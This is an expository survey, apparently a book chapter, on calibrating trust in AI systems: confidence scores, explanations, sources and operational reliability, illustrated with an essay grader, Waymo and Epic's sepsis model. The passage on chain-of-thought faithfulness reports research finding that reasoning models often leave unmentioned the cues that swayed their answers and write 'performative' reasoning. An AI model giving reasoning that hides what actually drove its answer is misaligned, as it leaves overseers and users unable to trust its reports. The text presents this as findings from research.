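Most chatbot users never see these numbers and have to judge an answer by how it reads. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much information is lost this way. Their 301 American participants each read a language model's answers to 40 questions, usually with explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers had recorded the model's confidence from its token probabilities but didn't show it to participants.

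The first experiment used the models' default explanations. People generally overestimated the models' accuracy, and their estimates had a much larger calibration error than the models' own confidence. People were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones.

| Model | Questions | Answers right | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of users' estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
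| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 55% | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | Multiple choice | 50% | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o (mini version) | Short trivia answers | 63% | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Some of the overestimation may come from the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues picked them to cover low and high model confidence about equally, so the set had more answers the model was unsure of than usual. People who expected a chatbot's normal accuracy would therefore have guessed too high. This doesn't explain why people were so poor at telling wrong answers from right ones, since the model's confidence separated the two fairly well on the same questions.

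In the second experiment, the explanations began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", or similar words. They were long, short, or limited to the answer and the statement of confidence. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. People's trust in an answer closely followed how sure the wording sounded. Trust also rose with length, although long explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones (the average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation).

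The wording in this experiment was unrelated to the model's actual confidence. To estimate the effect of matching the two, the researchers kept only the ratings in which they happened to match, such as "I am not sure" on an answer with low token probability. Among these ratings, people's calibration error was much smaller, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The improvement appeared with all three models, though a gap generally remained. This result is simulated, because nobody used a chatbot whose wording consistently matched its confidence. With practice, people might learn to take such a chatbot's expressions of doubt more seriously, or they might stop noticing them.

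Matching the wording to the model's confidence didn't make people's own answers more accurate. Participants in the multiple-choice experiments also answered the questions themselves, and they chose the model's answer 82 per cent of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model was right on 39 per cent of those questions. Participants could tell which of the model's answers were doubtful, but they didn't have better ones.

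### Confidence in newer models

These models are several generations old. Tests of newer ones have mostly measured the models' stated confidence, not how users interpret it, and the results vary widely.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models from the GPT-5, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3.1 families. They scored each answer by the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Someone who guesses among four options and honestly reports 25 per cent confidence scores 0.1875 on average. Five of the models did worse than that. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, at 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question. Larger models did better than smaller ones of the same generation, but newer models weren't always better.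 The worst score, 0.367, belonged to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's most recent models in the test.

*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports rapid improvement in calibration. In a group of models from June 2026, average confidence exceeded accuracy by up to 29 percentage points. In the July group, GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.2 points of its accuracy, and Claude Fable 5 was underconfident by about 6 points. However, a close match between average confidence and accuracy is little help in judging individual answers, and most of the June models were hardly more confident when right than when wrong.

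The same model can be well calibrated on one task and not on another. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, reports a chart-reading quiz in which GPT-5.6 Sol stated 98 per cent confidence on average and got 97 per cent right. Fable 5 also got 97 per cent right but stated only 89 per cent confidence, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 98 per cent and got 84 per cent right. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports that, for five of the six leading models tested, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether an answer was right or tended to be higher when it was wrong. Some models were consistently more confident than others, so a confidence score was better evidence of which model had produced it than of whether the answer was right.

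One explanation, which that paper takes from Xie and others, is that models trained to imitate example texts tend towards calibrated confidence, while training that rewards preferred or successful answers pushes them towards overconfidence. Developers could publish the results of such tests for each model, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, but *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that later releases did not include them. A school that wants to know whether "80 per cent" is accurate for its pupils' essays will probably have to check a sample itself.

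### Whether confidence scores improve decisions

Even accurate confidence scores may not improve decisions. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, had 72 people predict other people's incomes with help from a classifier. The scores helped them calibrate their trust, so they followed the classifier more when its confidence was high. But the scores alone didn't make the joint decisions more accurate. To improve accuracy, people also need to know something the classifier doesn't, so that they can correct its mistakes.

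For example, the teacher might see that the essay grader has low confidence in its grades for the 40 handwritten essays and mark them all herself. If she also finds the handwriting hard to read and gets only half of them right, the number of correct grades falls from 23 to 20. She would be right to doubt the system, but her own grades would be less accurate. The confidence scores would be more useful if low-confidence essays went to a colleague who reads the handwriting better, or back to the pupil to type.

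Users also weigh confidence scores against other information about a system. Rechkemmer and Yin showed 1,224 online workers the speed-dating predictions along with confidence scores and a stated overall accuracy of 60 or 90 per cent. Some workers saw only scores below 80 per cent, and others saw only scores above 80 per cent. After the first 20 of the 40 cases, the workers learned that the system had been right on either 55 or 95 per cent of those 20.

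High confidence scores affected how accurate people thought the system's predictions were more than how often they followed them. In the first half of the study, among people whose system was right 55 per cent of the time, high scores raised their estimates of its predictions' accuracy by 7 percentage points. The effect on how often they followed the predictions was small and could have been chance. Telling people that the system was 90 per cent accurate, rather than 60 per cent, raised their estimates by less than 3 points, but those who had disagreed with the system switched to its answer 5.5 points more often. Once people knew how the system had done on the first 20 cases, that record had by far the largest influence on whether they followed it, and confidence scores had no detectable effect.

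Rechkemmer and Yin worry that people rely too much on a record of only 20 cases and overlook useful confidence scores. Their experiment doesn't quite test this, because each person saw either all high scores or all low ones. It tests whether people follow a generally confident system more. They had little reason to, since the confident and unconfident systems made identical predictions in the second half. A teacher would instead use the scores to decide which of a system's grades to trust.

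Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues came closer to that situation in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*. They asked 184 people to solve 20 logic puzzles, then showed them advice labelled with high, medium or low confidence and let them change their answers. The researchers scripted the advice to be right half the time. The label was fitting on eight puzzles, with high confidence for right advice or low confidence for wrong advice, and misleading on seven, where this was reversed. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after advice with fitting labels and by 2 points after advice with misleading ones.

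People paid attention to the labels, including the bad ones. When correct advice was labeled low confidence, participants who had started with a wrong answer rejected it more often than not. When it was labeled high confidence, most of them accepted it. Every participant saw labels, so the experiment can't show how much better people do with good labels than with none.

### Withholding the doubtful answers

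If people handle confidence scores badly, a supplier could hide the scores and show only answers that score above a certain level. How many right answers this would withhold depends on how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) simulated a well-calibrated model that answers 25 per cent of questions wrongly and whose confidence has an AUC of 0.71. To cut the error rate to 5 per cent, the model would have to withhold 52 per cent of its correct answers, or 390 of the 750 it would get right out of 1,000 questions.

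With an AUC of 0.85, the loss would be about 28 per cent, and it would fall below 5 per cent only with an AUC of 0.95 or more. Most published methods score between 0.70 and 0.85 on factual questions. Some of those results come from GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini, so newer models may do better, but good calibration alone won't eliminate the loss.

A similar trade-off applies to the essay grader. Withholding its grades for all 40 handwritten essays would cut its error rate from 20 to 5 per cent, but would also withhold 23 of its 80 correct grades. A school can accept this because the teacher can mark those essays instead, whereas someone who gets no answer from a chatbot may have no other way to get one.

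Yona and colleagues propose that models still answer when they are unsure, but say that they are unsure. "I am confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I am uncertain" that it might give a different one. This is easier than knowing the truth, because it depends only on the model's internal state. A model can be consistently wrong, so it would still state some errors confidently. A model that hedged every answer would be no more informative than a permanent warning.

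They argue that hedging removes the trade-off between avoiding errors and giving useful answers, but it is more accurate to say that hedging leaves the trade-off to the user. If the simulated model hedged the answers it would otherwise withhold, almost two-thirds of the hedged answers would be right. A user who ignored them all would miss as many correct answers as if the model had withheld them, and one who believed them all would be back to a 25 per cent error rate. Hedging benefits users who can check a hedged answer or safely act on one that is probably right.

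### An experiment with chatbot labels

The largest of these experiments tested how such signals might look in a chatbot. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 American users of generative AI a screenshot of a single question and answer. The question concerned the care of a snake plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood-pressure drug, and the answer was either right or wrong. Each person saw one of six designs:

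- a label reading high or low confidence
- the same label in a more prominent speech bubble
- a percentage, either 85 or 30
- icons for sources
- icons for sources with a sentence suggesting high or low confidence
- no indicator.

Participants rated the answer's accuracy and their trust in the chatbot on five-point scales. Then they learned whether the answer was right and rated their trust again.

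The differences between designs were small. The plain label and the source icons produced slightly more trust than the percentage, but no design differed reliably in trust from having no indicator. No two designs differed reliably in perceived accuracy. The level of confidence shown mattered a little more. On average, people rated the accuracy of answers marked as high confidence at 3.77 and those marked as low confidence at 3.62. The difference in ratings between right and wrong answers was about the same size.

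Once people learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer affected their trust. By then they didn't need an estimate of how likely the answer was to be right, so the lack of effect is less discouraging than it sounds. Trust rose by about half a point when the answer was right and fell by 1.4 points when it was wrong.

The experiment also can't show whether confidence labels improve calibration. Warren and colleagues attached high and low confidence to right and wrong answers alike, so anyone who followed the labels would have judged the answers no better than someone who ignored them. Participants saw only one answer and had nothing to decide, so they may have paid less attention to the labels than they would when using a real system.

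### Do people ignore or misread uncertainty?

People responded much more strongly to displayed confidence when it varied from answer to answer, as it did in the studies by Steyvers and colleagues and Fregosi and colleagues. The weak effects in Warren and colleagues' experiment and Rechkemmer and Yin's results on behaviour support the common objection that people will ignore displayed confidence, but each person in those two studies saw only one level of it. The tasks differed in other ways too, but a contrast between answers probably makes a signal easier to notice and use. If so, users will learn to ignore the number when a model states 90 to 100 per cent confidence on everything.

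Some users misread confidence scores. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users, all under 30, about what a confidence score such as 85 per cent meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already double-checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview. Eight people are too few to show how common each reading is, but a teacher who assumed the system had already double-checked its answer would skip the check that the score should help her plan.

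Verbal labels can be misread too, because people differ widely in what they take "very confident" to mean. Fregosi and colleagues point out that researchers themselves have treated 75 per cent as high confidence in one study and medium in another. A supplier could state the meaning in the label, for example "Of 100 grades marked low confidence, about 58 were right". That would rule out most of the misreadings in the interviews, though it would need testing with teachers.

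Warren and colleagues suggest that deliberately cautious scores may be preferable, because a confident mistake damages trust more than a hesitant correct answer does. But participants in Fregosi and colleagues' study often rejected correct advice when its label understated how reliable it was. If the grader marked the typed essays as doubtful to be safe, the teacher might spend an evening rereading 60 essays to find three errors.

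## Explaining answers and showing sources

From a confidence score, a teacher can see which grades to doubt, but not what might be wrong with them. An explanation could fill that gap. If the essay grader gives a B with the comment "no evidence for the second point", she can look for the evidence, and if she finds it she can raise the grade. The case for explanations as a way to calibrate trust has four premises:

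1. The explanation reflects how the system reached its answer.
2. The user can understand the explanation.
3. The user will examine it.
4. Examining it exposes the system's errors.

If all four hold, people will accept right answers and reject wrong ones, and their trust will come to match the system's accuracy.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it describes what produced the answer, and merely plausible if it sounds like a good reason but played no part in producing the answer. Suppose the essay grader gives low grades to short essays, whatever they contain. A faithful comment would be "this essay got a C because it is short". A merely plausible one would be "the argument needs more development", which is true of most short essays but would never tell the teacher that length had decided the grade. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fostering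 Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that chatbots typically offer evidence for an answer, and that this evidence doesn't necessarily reflect how the chatbot produced it.

Many recent language models write out their reasoning step by step, in what is known as a chain of thought, before they answer. To test whether this text reflects how the model reached its answer, researchers add a cue to a question, such as a remark that the answer is probably B. If the model then switches to B, the cue influenced it, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the cue. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, ran this test on multiple-choice exam questions. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason in writing, described the cue's influence 59 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for a DeepSeek model without that training.

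About two times in five, someone who read DeepSeek-R1's reasoning would not have learned what had swayed the answer. The figure may differ for other tasks. *Lie to Me* (2026), a later study of reasoning models, cites evidence that faithfulness depends on the task and on how the reasoning is structured, as well as on the model. A model that mentions a planted cue may also leave out other influences, and Chua and Evans acknowledge that they measured only one aspect of faithfulness.

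Written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer, according to research reviewed in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026). A model probably needs it for a long calculation. In other cases the reasoning is "performative", meaning the model keeps writing it long after settling on an answer. One simple check, described in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026), is to ask for the answer without any reasoning. If the answer stays the same, the reasoning may have been unnecessary. This may well be true of essay grades, because a model can produce a grade without writing any reasoning.

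A school could also test the comments. *Position* (2026), a paper about training language models to be self-consistent, describes changing the factors a model named as decisive and checking whether its answer changes to match. If a comment says an essay missed an A for lack of quotations, the teacher can add relevant quotations and resubmit it. One unchanged grade proves little, because the essay may have had other faults. But if adding quotations almost never raises the grades, the comments don't describe what determines the grades.

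An unfaithful explanation can still be useful. If a model guesses the answer to a maths problem and then writes a valid proof, the user can check the proof regardless of how the model reached the answer. Faithfulness matters most for faults that a single answer doesn't reveal. Suppose the grader marks down phrasing typical of pupils who learned English late, but its comments cover only structure and evidence. The teacher could check each comment against the essay, find them all fair, and miss the bias.

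### What readers make of the reasoning

Even when written reasoning does shape the answer, it may not do so in the way a reader supposes. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) took reasoning that two models had written for simple arithmetic problems. To find out which earlier sentences a later one depended on, they deleted the earlier sentences one at a time and had the model rewrite the later one. They then asked 80 people with university degrees to pick the influential sentence from four candidates. Over 50 questions, participants were right 29 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent expected from guessing. On questions where at least half of them agreed, the most popular choice was right about 40 per cent of the time.

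In one problem about a man who runs 60-metre sprints, the later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The sentence that mattered was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Deleting the earlier sentence that gave the distance made no difference, though a reader would naturally pick that one.

This is good evidence that people can't trace how the text steers the model, but weaker evidence that they can't use the text. The distance also appeared in the problem itself, which may be why the model didn't need the sentence. Readers could still have checked the total by multiplying.

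The explanations that people find clearest are also not always the most helpful. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) had 288 people decide on loan applications with different kinds of AI help. Some saw counterfactual explanations, which state what would have changed the AI's answer, such as a higher income. Participants found these harder to understand but made better decisions with them. Explanations that showed how much each fact about the applicant had influenced the AI's answer did not improve their decisions.

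### Whether people read explanations

People may not read the explanations that come with an AI's suggestions, though researchers have tended to assume that they do. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) admit that they assumed this too, until they saw their data. Their 283 participants predicted whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out, making a first choice, seeing an AI's suggestion and then making a final choice. Most also saw an explanation of which facts had influenced the suggestion. The researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong option in one explanation. Of the participants who received it, 87 per cent didn't follow the instruction, and the researchers concluded that they hadn't read the explanation closely.

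These participants had little reason to read closely, because this was the easiest case in the set and the AI agreed with their first choice. Across all cases, people spent about half as long on a suggestion that agreed with them as on one that didn't. This is a sensible way to save time, but it means explanations get the least attention when the user and the AI make the same mistake.

When the AI disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer 48 per cent of the time if it was right and 34 per cent if it was wrong. Text explanations seemed especially persuasive to people with no experience of AI. These participants switched 77 per cent of the time when the AI was right and 73 per cent when it was wrong, so they barely distinguished good advice from bad. Among people with AI experience, the figures were 51 and 37 per cent. The comparison between formats is rough, because the researchers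 tested text and bar charts in a later round, with a different AI model from the one used for highlighting and no explanation.

Designers can try to make people think before they accept an answer, an approach called cognitive forcing. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested it on 199 people, who looked at photographs of meals and chose an ingredient to replace and a substitute for it to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI failed to recognise the most starchy or sugary ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Everyone who had the AI's help could see explanations, some immediately and others only after clicking a button, waiting 30 seconds or committing to their own answer. The table shows how well people chose the ingredient to remove.

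| | No AI | Explanation shown immediately | Click, wait or commit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right choice, meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice on those meals | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced overreliance, but on the meals the AI got wrong, people still did much better with no AI. Those meals were a quarter of the total, so the 19-point improvement on them should have raised overall accuracy by almost 5 points, but it rose by only 1. This suggests that forcing also led people to reject some good advice, though the figures are too imprecise to be sure.

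Participants rated the forcing designs, with their extra steps, as more complex than the others, though no more mentally demanding. People who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A school that chose its software based on teachers' preferences might therefore pick the version that protects them least from the AI's mistakes.

### Whether explanations expose errors

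Reading an explanation carefully helps little if wrong answers come with explanations as convincing as those for right ones. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) designed the experiments in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* to address a weakness in earlier research. Studies had found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its answers, but the AI was more accurate than the people, so they could have improved just by following it more often.

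Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive or negative, or to answer law school admission questions. One group worked alone. The others saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and some of them also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation usually highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI, and for the law school questions it was a short written argument.

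On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. People shown the AI's answer and confidence reached 89 per cent, and those also shown an explanation reached 88 per cent. Explanations brought no significant improvement on the other two tasks either. They generally made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

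Book reviews were a partial exception, because explaining the AI's answer improved people's accuracy by 5 per cent when the AI was wrong. Most of its mistakes were on reviews that people found easy, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed these mistakes and learned to rely on the AI less.

The law school questions show why an explanation may not expose an error. One of the researchers condensed textbook explanations for the correct options and made up arguments for the wrong ones, in the same tone and of similar length. A language model asked to justify a wrong answer does much the same. Readers who know the subject may spot the error, but those who most need help are the least likely to.

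People can recognize some bad explanations. Kim and colleagues gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with answers from a fictional chatbot. Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, but only 3 of the 12 explanations of wrong answers did so. Sometimes the content of an explanation hardly seems to matter. In Lai and Tan's study, highlighting random words led participants to follow a program more.

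Bansal and colleagues also tried giving reasons for the second most likely answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI's low-confidence answers less often, but their accuracy didn't improve significantly. They may have become more suspicious of the AI's answer without knowing the right one.

### Making errors cheap to find

Explanations help more when they make checking the AI's answer easier than doing the task from scratch. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) showed this in five experiments with 731 people. Participants chose which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path to that exit, and whenever the AI was wrong, the path ran through a wall.

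In small and medium-sized mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. In the largest mazes, which were hard to solve without help, the path reduced overreliance. Written directions ("left, up, right") didn't, presumably because tracing them through the maze was tedious. In one version, the path changed colour after it crossed a wall, and the 15 people who saw it accepted no wrong answers. People also relied less on wrong answers when they earned 50 cents for a correct answer instead of 1 cent.

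Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance isn't an unavoidable bias. People weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, so an explanation that reduces the effort will lead to more checks. The same reasoning applies to the teacher, for whom the typed essays, with their error rate of 5 per cent, weren't worth checking when a check took 5 minutes. If each comment now points to the lines that decided the grade, and a check takes 1 minute, the error rate above which checking saves time falls from about 8 per cent to below 2. Checking all 60 typed essays would take an hour and could save her the three hours that their three errors would otherwise take up.

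A quick check may miss some errors, though. If the grader missed a strong final paragraph, its comment won't cite it, and a teacher who reads only the cited lines will miss it too.

Explanations for the mazes were also easier to check than explanations for most real tasks. A path that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves that the exit is right, and a path that crosses a wall is visibly wrong. The written steps of a calculation come close to this kind of proof. An argument that an essay deserves a B can't prove that the grade is right, because someone could write a respectable argument for a C.

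### Why more trust isn't better calibration

Many researchers have studied whether explanations increase trust, and on average explanations seem to go with slightly more of it. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2. The abstract calls this moderate, but the paper itself calls it weak, which is fairer because it accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in trust. Results varied between studies by much more than chance would explain.

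A higher correlation between explanations and trust wouldn't mean that the explanations were more useful. Suppose the grader's comments lead the teacher to accept ten more right grades and ten more wrong ones. A questionnaire would probably show that she trusts the system more, although she is no better at telling which grades are right. Now suppose they lead her to accept ten more right grades and reject ten more wrong ones. She now judges the system much better, yet her overall trust may not have changed. Good explanations of a poor system ought to lower her trust. Atf and Lewis themselves quote Rudin and others, who argue that interpretable models may produce distrust and that their value is in letting users decide whether to trust them.

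A correlation also leaves open what causes what. People who already trust a system may be more inclined to find its explanations clear.

### Sources and other checking aids

A source lets the user check an answer against something the AI didn't write. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, adding clickable links to answers increased reliance on the right ones, though by less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on the wrong ones.

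Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three checking aids. An AI had supposedly extracted facts from conservation articles, such as a study's location or main finding, and 162 people judged whether each fact was correct. The researchers had replaced about 30 per cent of the facts with plausible falsehoods. One group could open the full article. A second saw the three paragraphs that a search program had matched most closely to the fact, and a third saw an explanation by a language model.

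| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 46 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Judgements that were right | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| AI answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Right answers accepted (estimate) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted (estimate) | 26% | 19% | 60% |

The two rows of estimates are calculated from the rows above them, assuming that exactly 30 per cent of the answers in each group were wrong. The groups didn't differ significantly in overall accuracy, so someone who looked only at that figure might choose explanations because that group was fastest. But the purpose of the exercise was to spot wrong answers, and people who saw explanations were much worse at it. They also rated the AI as more trustworthy, at 5.4 out of 7 compared with 4.1 and 4.3 in the other groups, although its answers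 were equally accurate for everyone.

The explanations in this experiment were one-sided. The researchers instructed the language model to justify each answer, but told participants that a different AI would check whether the answer was correct and explain its assessment. Anyone who believed this had good reason to accept the explanation, and participants in this group couldn't open the article to check. A model instructed to look for errors might have helped more.

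The passages were a reasonable compromise, though people who saw them rejected more correct answers than people who had the full article. Three paragraphs may leave out some of the evidence, especially for an answer that draws on the whole article. For lists and summaries, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with explanations. They also seemed more accurate than people with passages, but that difference could be due to chance.

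A link given as a source may lead nowhere, to a page that doesn't support the claim, or to a page that supports it but is wrong. Kim and colleagues cite an evaluation by Liu and others, who found that the answers of popular AI search engines often contained inaccurate citations and unsupported statements. They also cite a case study in which ChatGPT made up medical references. Both concern older systems, so they don't show how often this happens now, but Kim and colleagues ran into the same problems in their own studies.

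A citation that doesn't support the claim does the most damage when nobody opens it, because users take the link itself as a sign that the answer has backing. In another study that Kim and colleagues mention, participants rarely clicked on the links. (In recorded chats, few answers contained a link.) A passage shown beside the answer saves the user the click, provided the software copies it from the source. If the language model writes the quotation itself, the user still has to open the source to check that the words are there.

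Questions that prompt users to reflect may also help. Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, tested such questions with people choosing meals for someone with diabetes and found no significant improvement in accuracy. But they had only 18 people in each group, so they could easily have missed a real benefit.

### When an explanation calibrates trust

An explanation can calibrate trust if it tends to look worse when the answer is wrong, and if the user can see this with less effort than redoing the task would take. The user also needs a reason to look, such as a disagreement with the AI or a serious mistake to avoid. If the system could produce an equally good explanation for any answer and the user has nothing to compare it with, the explanation persuades without helping the user judge whether the answer is right.

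An AI essay grader's comments can help a teacher check a grade if they are specific to the essay. "Shows a developing sense of argument" could describe half the class's essays, so it doesn't help her judge whether a B is right. But she can check "The pupil writes that Macbeth feels no guilt, then quotes a line in which he does" in a few seconds. If the line isn't in the essay, or the pupil has explained the contradiction, the comment is wrong and the error may have affected the grade.

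A school could test whether an AI marking system's comments can help teachers catch wrong grades. It would choose essays whose grades experienced markers have already agreed on, ask the system to justify several grades for each one, say an A, a B and a C, and show teachers the comments without the grades. If teachers can usually pick out the comment that goes with the markers' grade, the comments contain information that could help. If they can't, the comments may still be worth having, since the pupil may have a right to an explanation, but teachers shouldn't take a convincing comment as a sign that the grade is right.

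## Operational trust: whether the system works dependably where it is used

Operational trust concerns whether the essay grader will work as well next month as it does now, and whether anyone will notice if it doesn't. Error rates, confidence scores and explanations help a teacher judge whether a grade is right, but she can learn little from them about either question. Operational trust applies to the whole system the school uses, and a model's test score describes only one part of it. The system consists of the current version of the software, the scanner that feeds it, the teachers who review the grades, the supplier who maintains it, and the procedures for when something goes wrong.

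In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 43 papers from two major AI ethics conferences. They found that the research often emphasised technical precision and explored the social and institutional setting less.

The table lists what a school would need to assess, and who is usually in a position to find out.

| What to assess | Question | Who can usually find out |
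|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the same essay get the same grade twice? | Any teacher |
| Local accuracy | Are the grades right for this school's pupils? | The school, with experienced markers |
| Unusual conditions | What happens with a missing page or a network failure? | The school, in part |
| Updates | What has changed, and did the school hear beforehand? | The supplier |
| Security | Can outsiders read or alter essays and grades? | The supplier and outside testers |
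| Monitoring | Would anyone notice if the grades got worse? | The school and the supplier |
| Correction | How long does it take to find, report and fix an error? | The school and the supplier, from past faults |

Consistency is the easiest to check, and checking it also reveals some errors. If an essay gets a B on Monday and a C on Thursday, at least one of those grades is wrong. So if 10 per cent of essays get a different grade the second time, at least 5 per cent of all the grades from both rounds are wrong. The teacher can work this out without asking an experienced marker. However, the check doesn't detect errors that the system repeats, so a perfectly consistent system may still be wrong every time.

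### Waymo's crash record and its freeway ban

Waymo's driverless taxis show that a system can perform well overall and still operate unreliably in some situations. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were in 82 per cent fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles nevertheless barred the cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard". Six days earlier, three of them had entered an active construction closure near Burlingame. In a separate incident in San Francisco, another had tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

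The crash figure is still credible despite the ban. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, reached a similar figure from older data. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared driverless cars' crashes with police-recorded crashes of human drivers. According to IIHS's summary of the study, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's cars had 81 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers between 2021 and 2024.

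Both the record and the ban can be justified, because they concern different things. Waymo says the recent incidents involved no injuries or collisions, so they would not appear in a count of crashes. The crash figure is also an average over all kinds of driving. Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California only in November 2025, so most of the 270 million miles were probably on ordinary streets.

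Driving into a construction closure is a performance error, but the DMV's case rested largely on what happened after earlier errors. Similar incidents in May had already led to a restriction and to corrective action by Waymo, which gradually resumed freeway rides from late July. Its cars then kept entering construction zones. Because a known fault persisted after an attempt to fix it, this was also an operational failure, even if the fault is rare.

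After the ban, Waymo also paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets but continued to operate on city streets. Before it can return to California's freeways, it must prove that its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions, as Paoletto (2026) explains in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. More crash-free miles on city streets would not show that the cars can handle these conditions on freeways.

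### When a supplier's figure fails locally

Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers also varies between cities. In the IIHS data, its overall crash rate was 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers, but the difference was 76 per cent in Phoenix, 71 per cent in Los Angeles and only 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4 per cent higher than that of human drivers, though it had driven relatively little there. Some of the variation may be chance, since the whole comparison is based on 64 driverless crashes. Still, a passenger in San Francisco who relied on the overall figure would have expected about twice the advantage that the local data showed.

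Hospitals had a more serious version of this problem with a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, whose patient-record software many American hospitals use, supplied the model and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays in which patients developed sepsis, or 67 per cent. It also raised alerts in 6,971 stays, but the patient had sepsis in only 12 per cent of them. Staff would have had to look into about eight alerts to find one real case, and false alarms this frequent lead people to ignore alerts.

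Part of the gap may come from Epic and the researchers defining sepsis differently. Epic also objected that the test left out the tuning that hospitals were supposed to do before using the model. If so, a hospital that skipped the tuning was not using the product that Epic's figures described. In 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model, changed its definition of when sepsis begins, and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using it. The 2021 results therefore describe an old version, but they are still a good reason to ask where a supplier's figure comes from.

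A school can predict some local failures with simple arithmetic. The essay grader gets 95 per cent of typed essays right and 57.5 per cent of handwritten ones. In the supplier's test, 60 per cent of the essays were typed, so the system got 80 per cent right overall. In a school where only 10 per cent are typed, it would get about 61 per cent right, even though the supplier's report was accurate.

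The calculation works only for differences the supplier measured. It can't allow for a marking scheme that is new to the system, or for pupils whose handwriting is worse than in the test. In those cases, the school needs experienced markers to grade a sample of its own pupils' essays.

### Updates and learned error patterns

A school's local test applies only to the version it tested. Sataua quotes Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, on the same problem with Waymo. The company's software and vehicles change constantly, so the cars on the road today may differ from those that drove many of the recorded miles.

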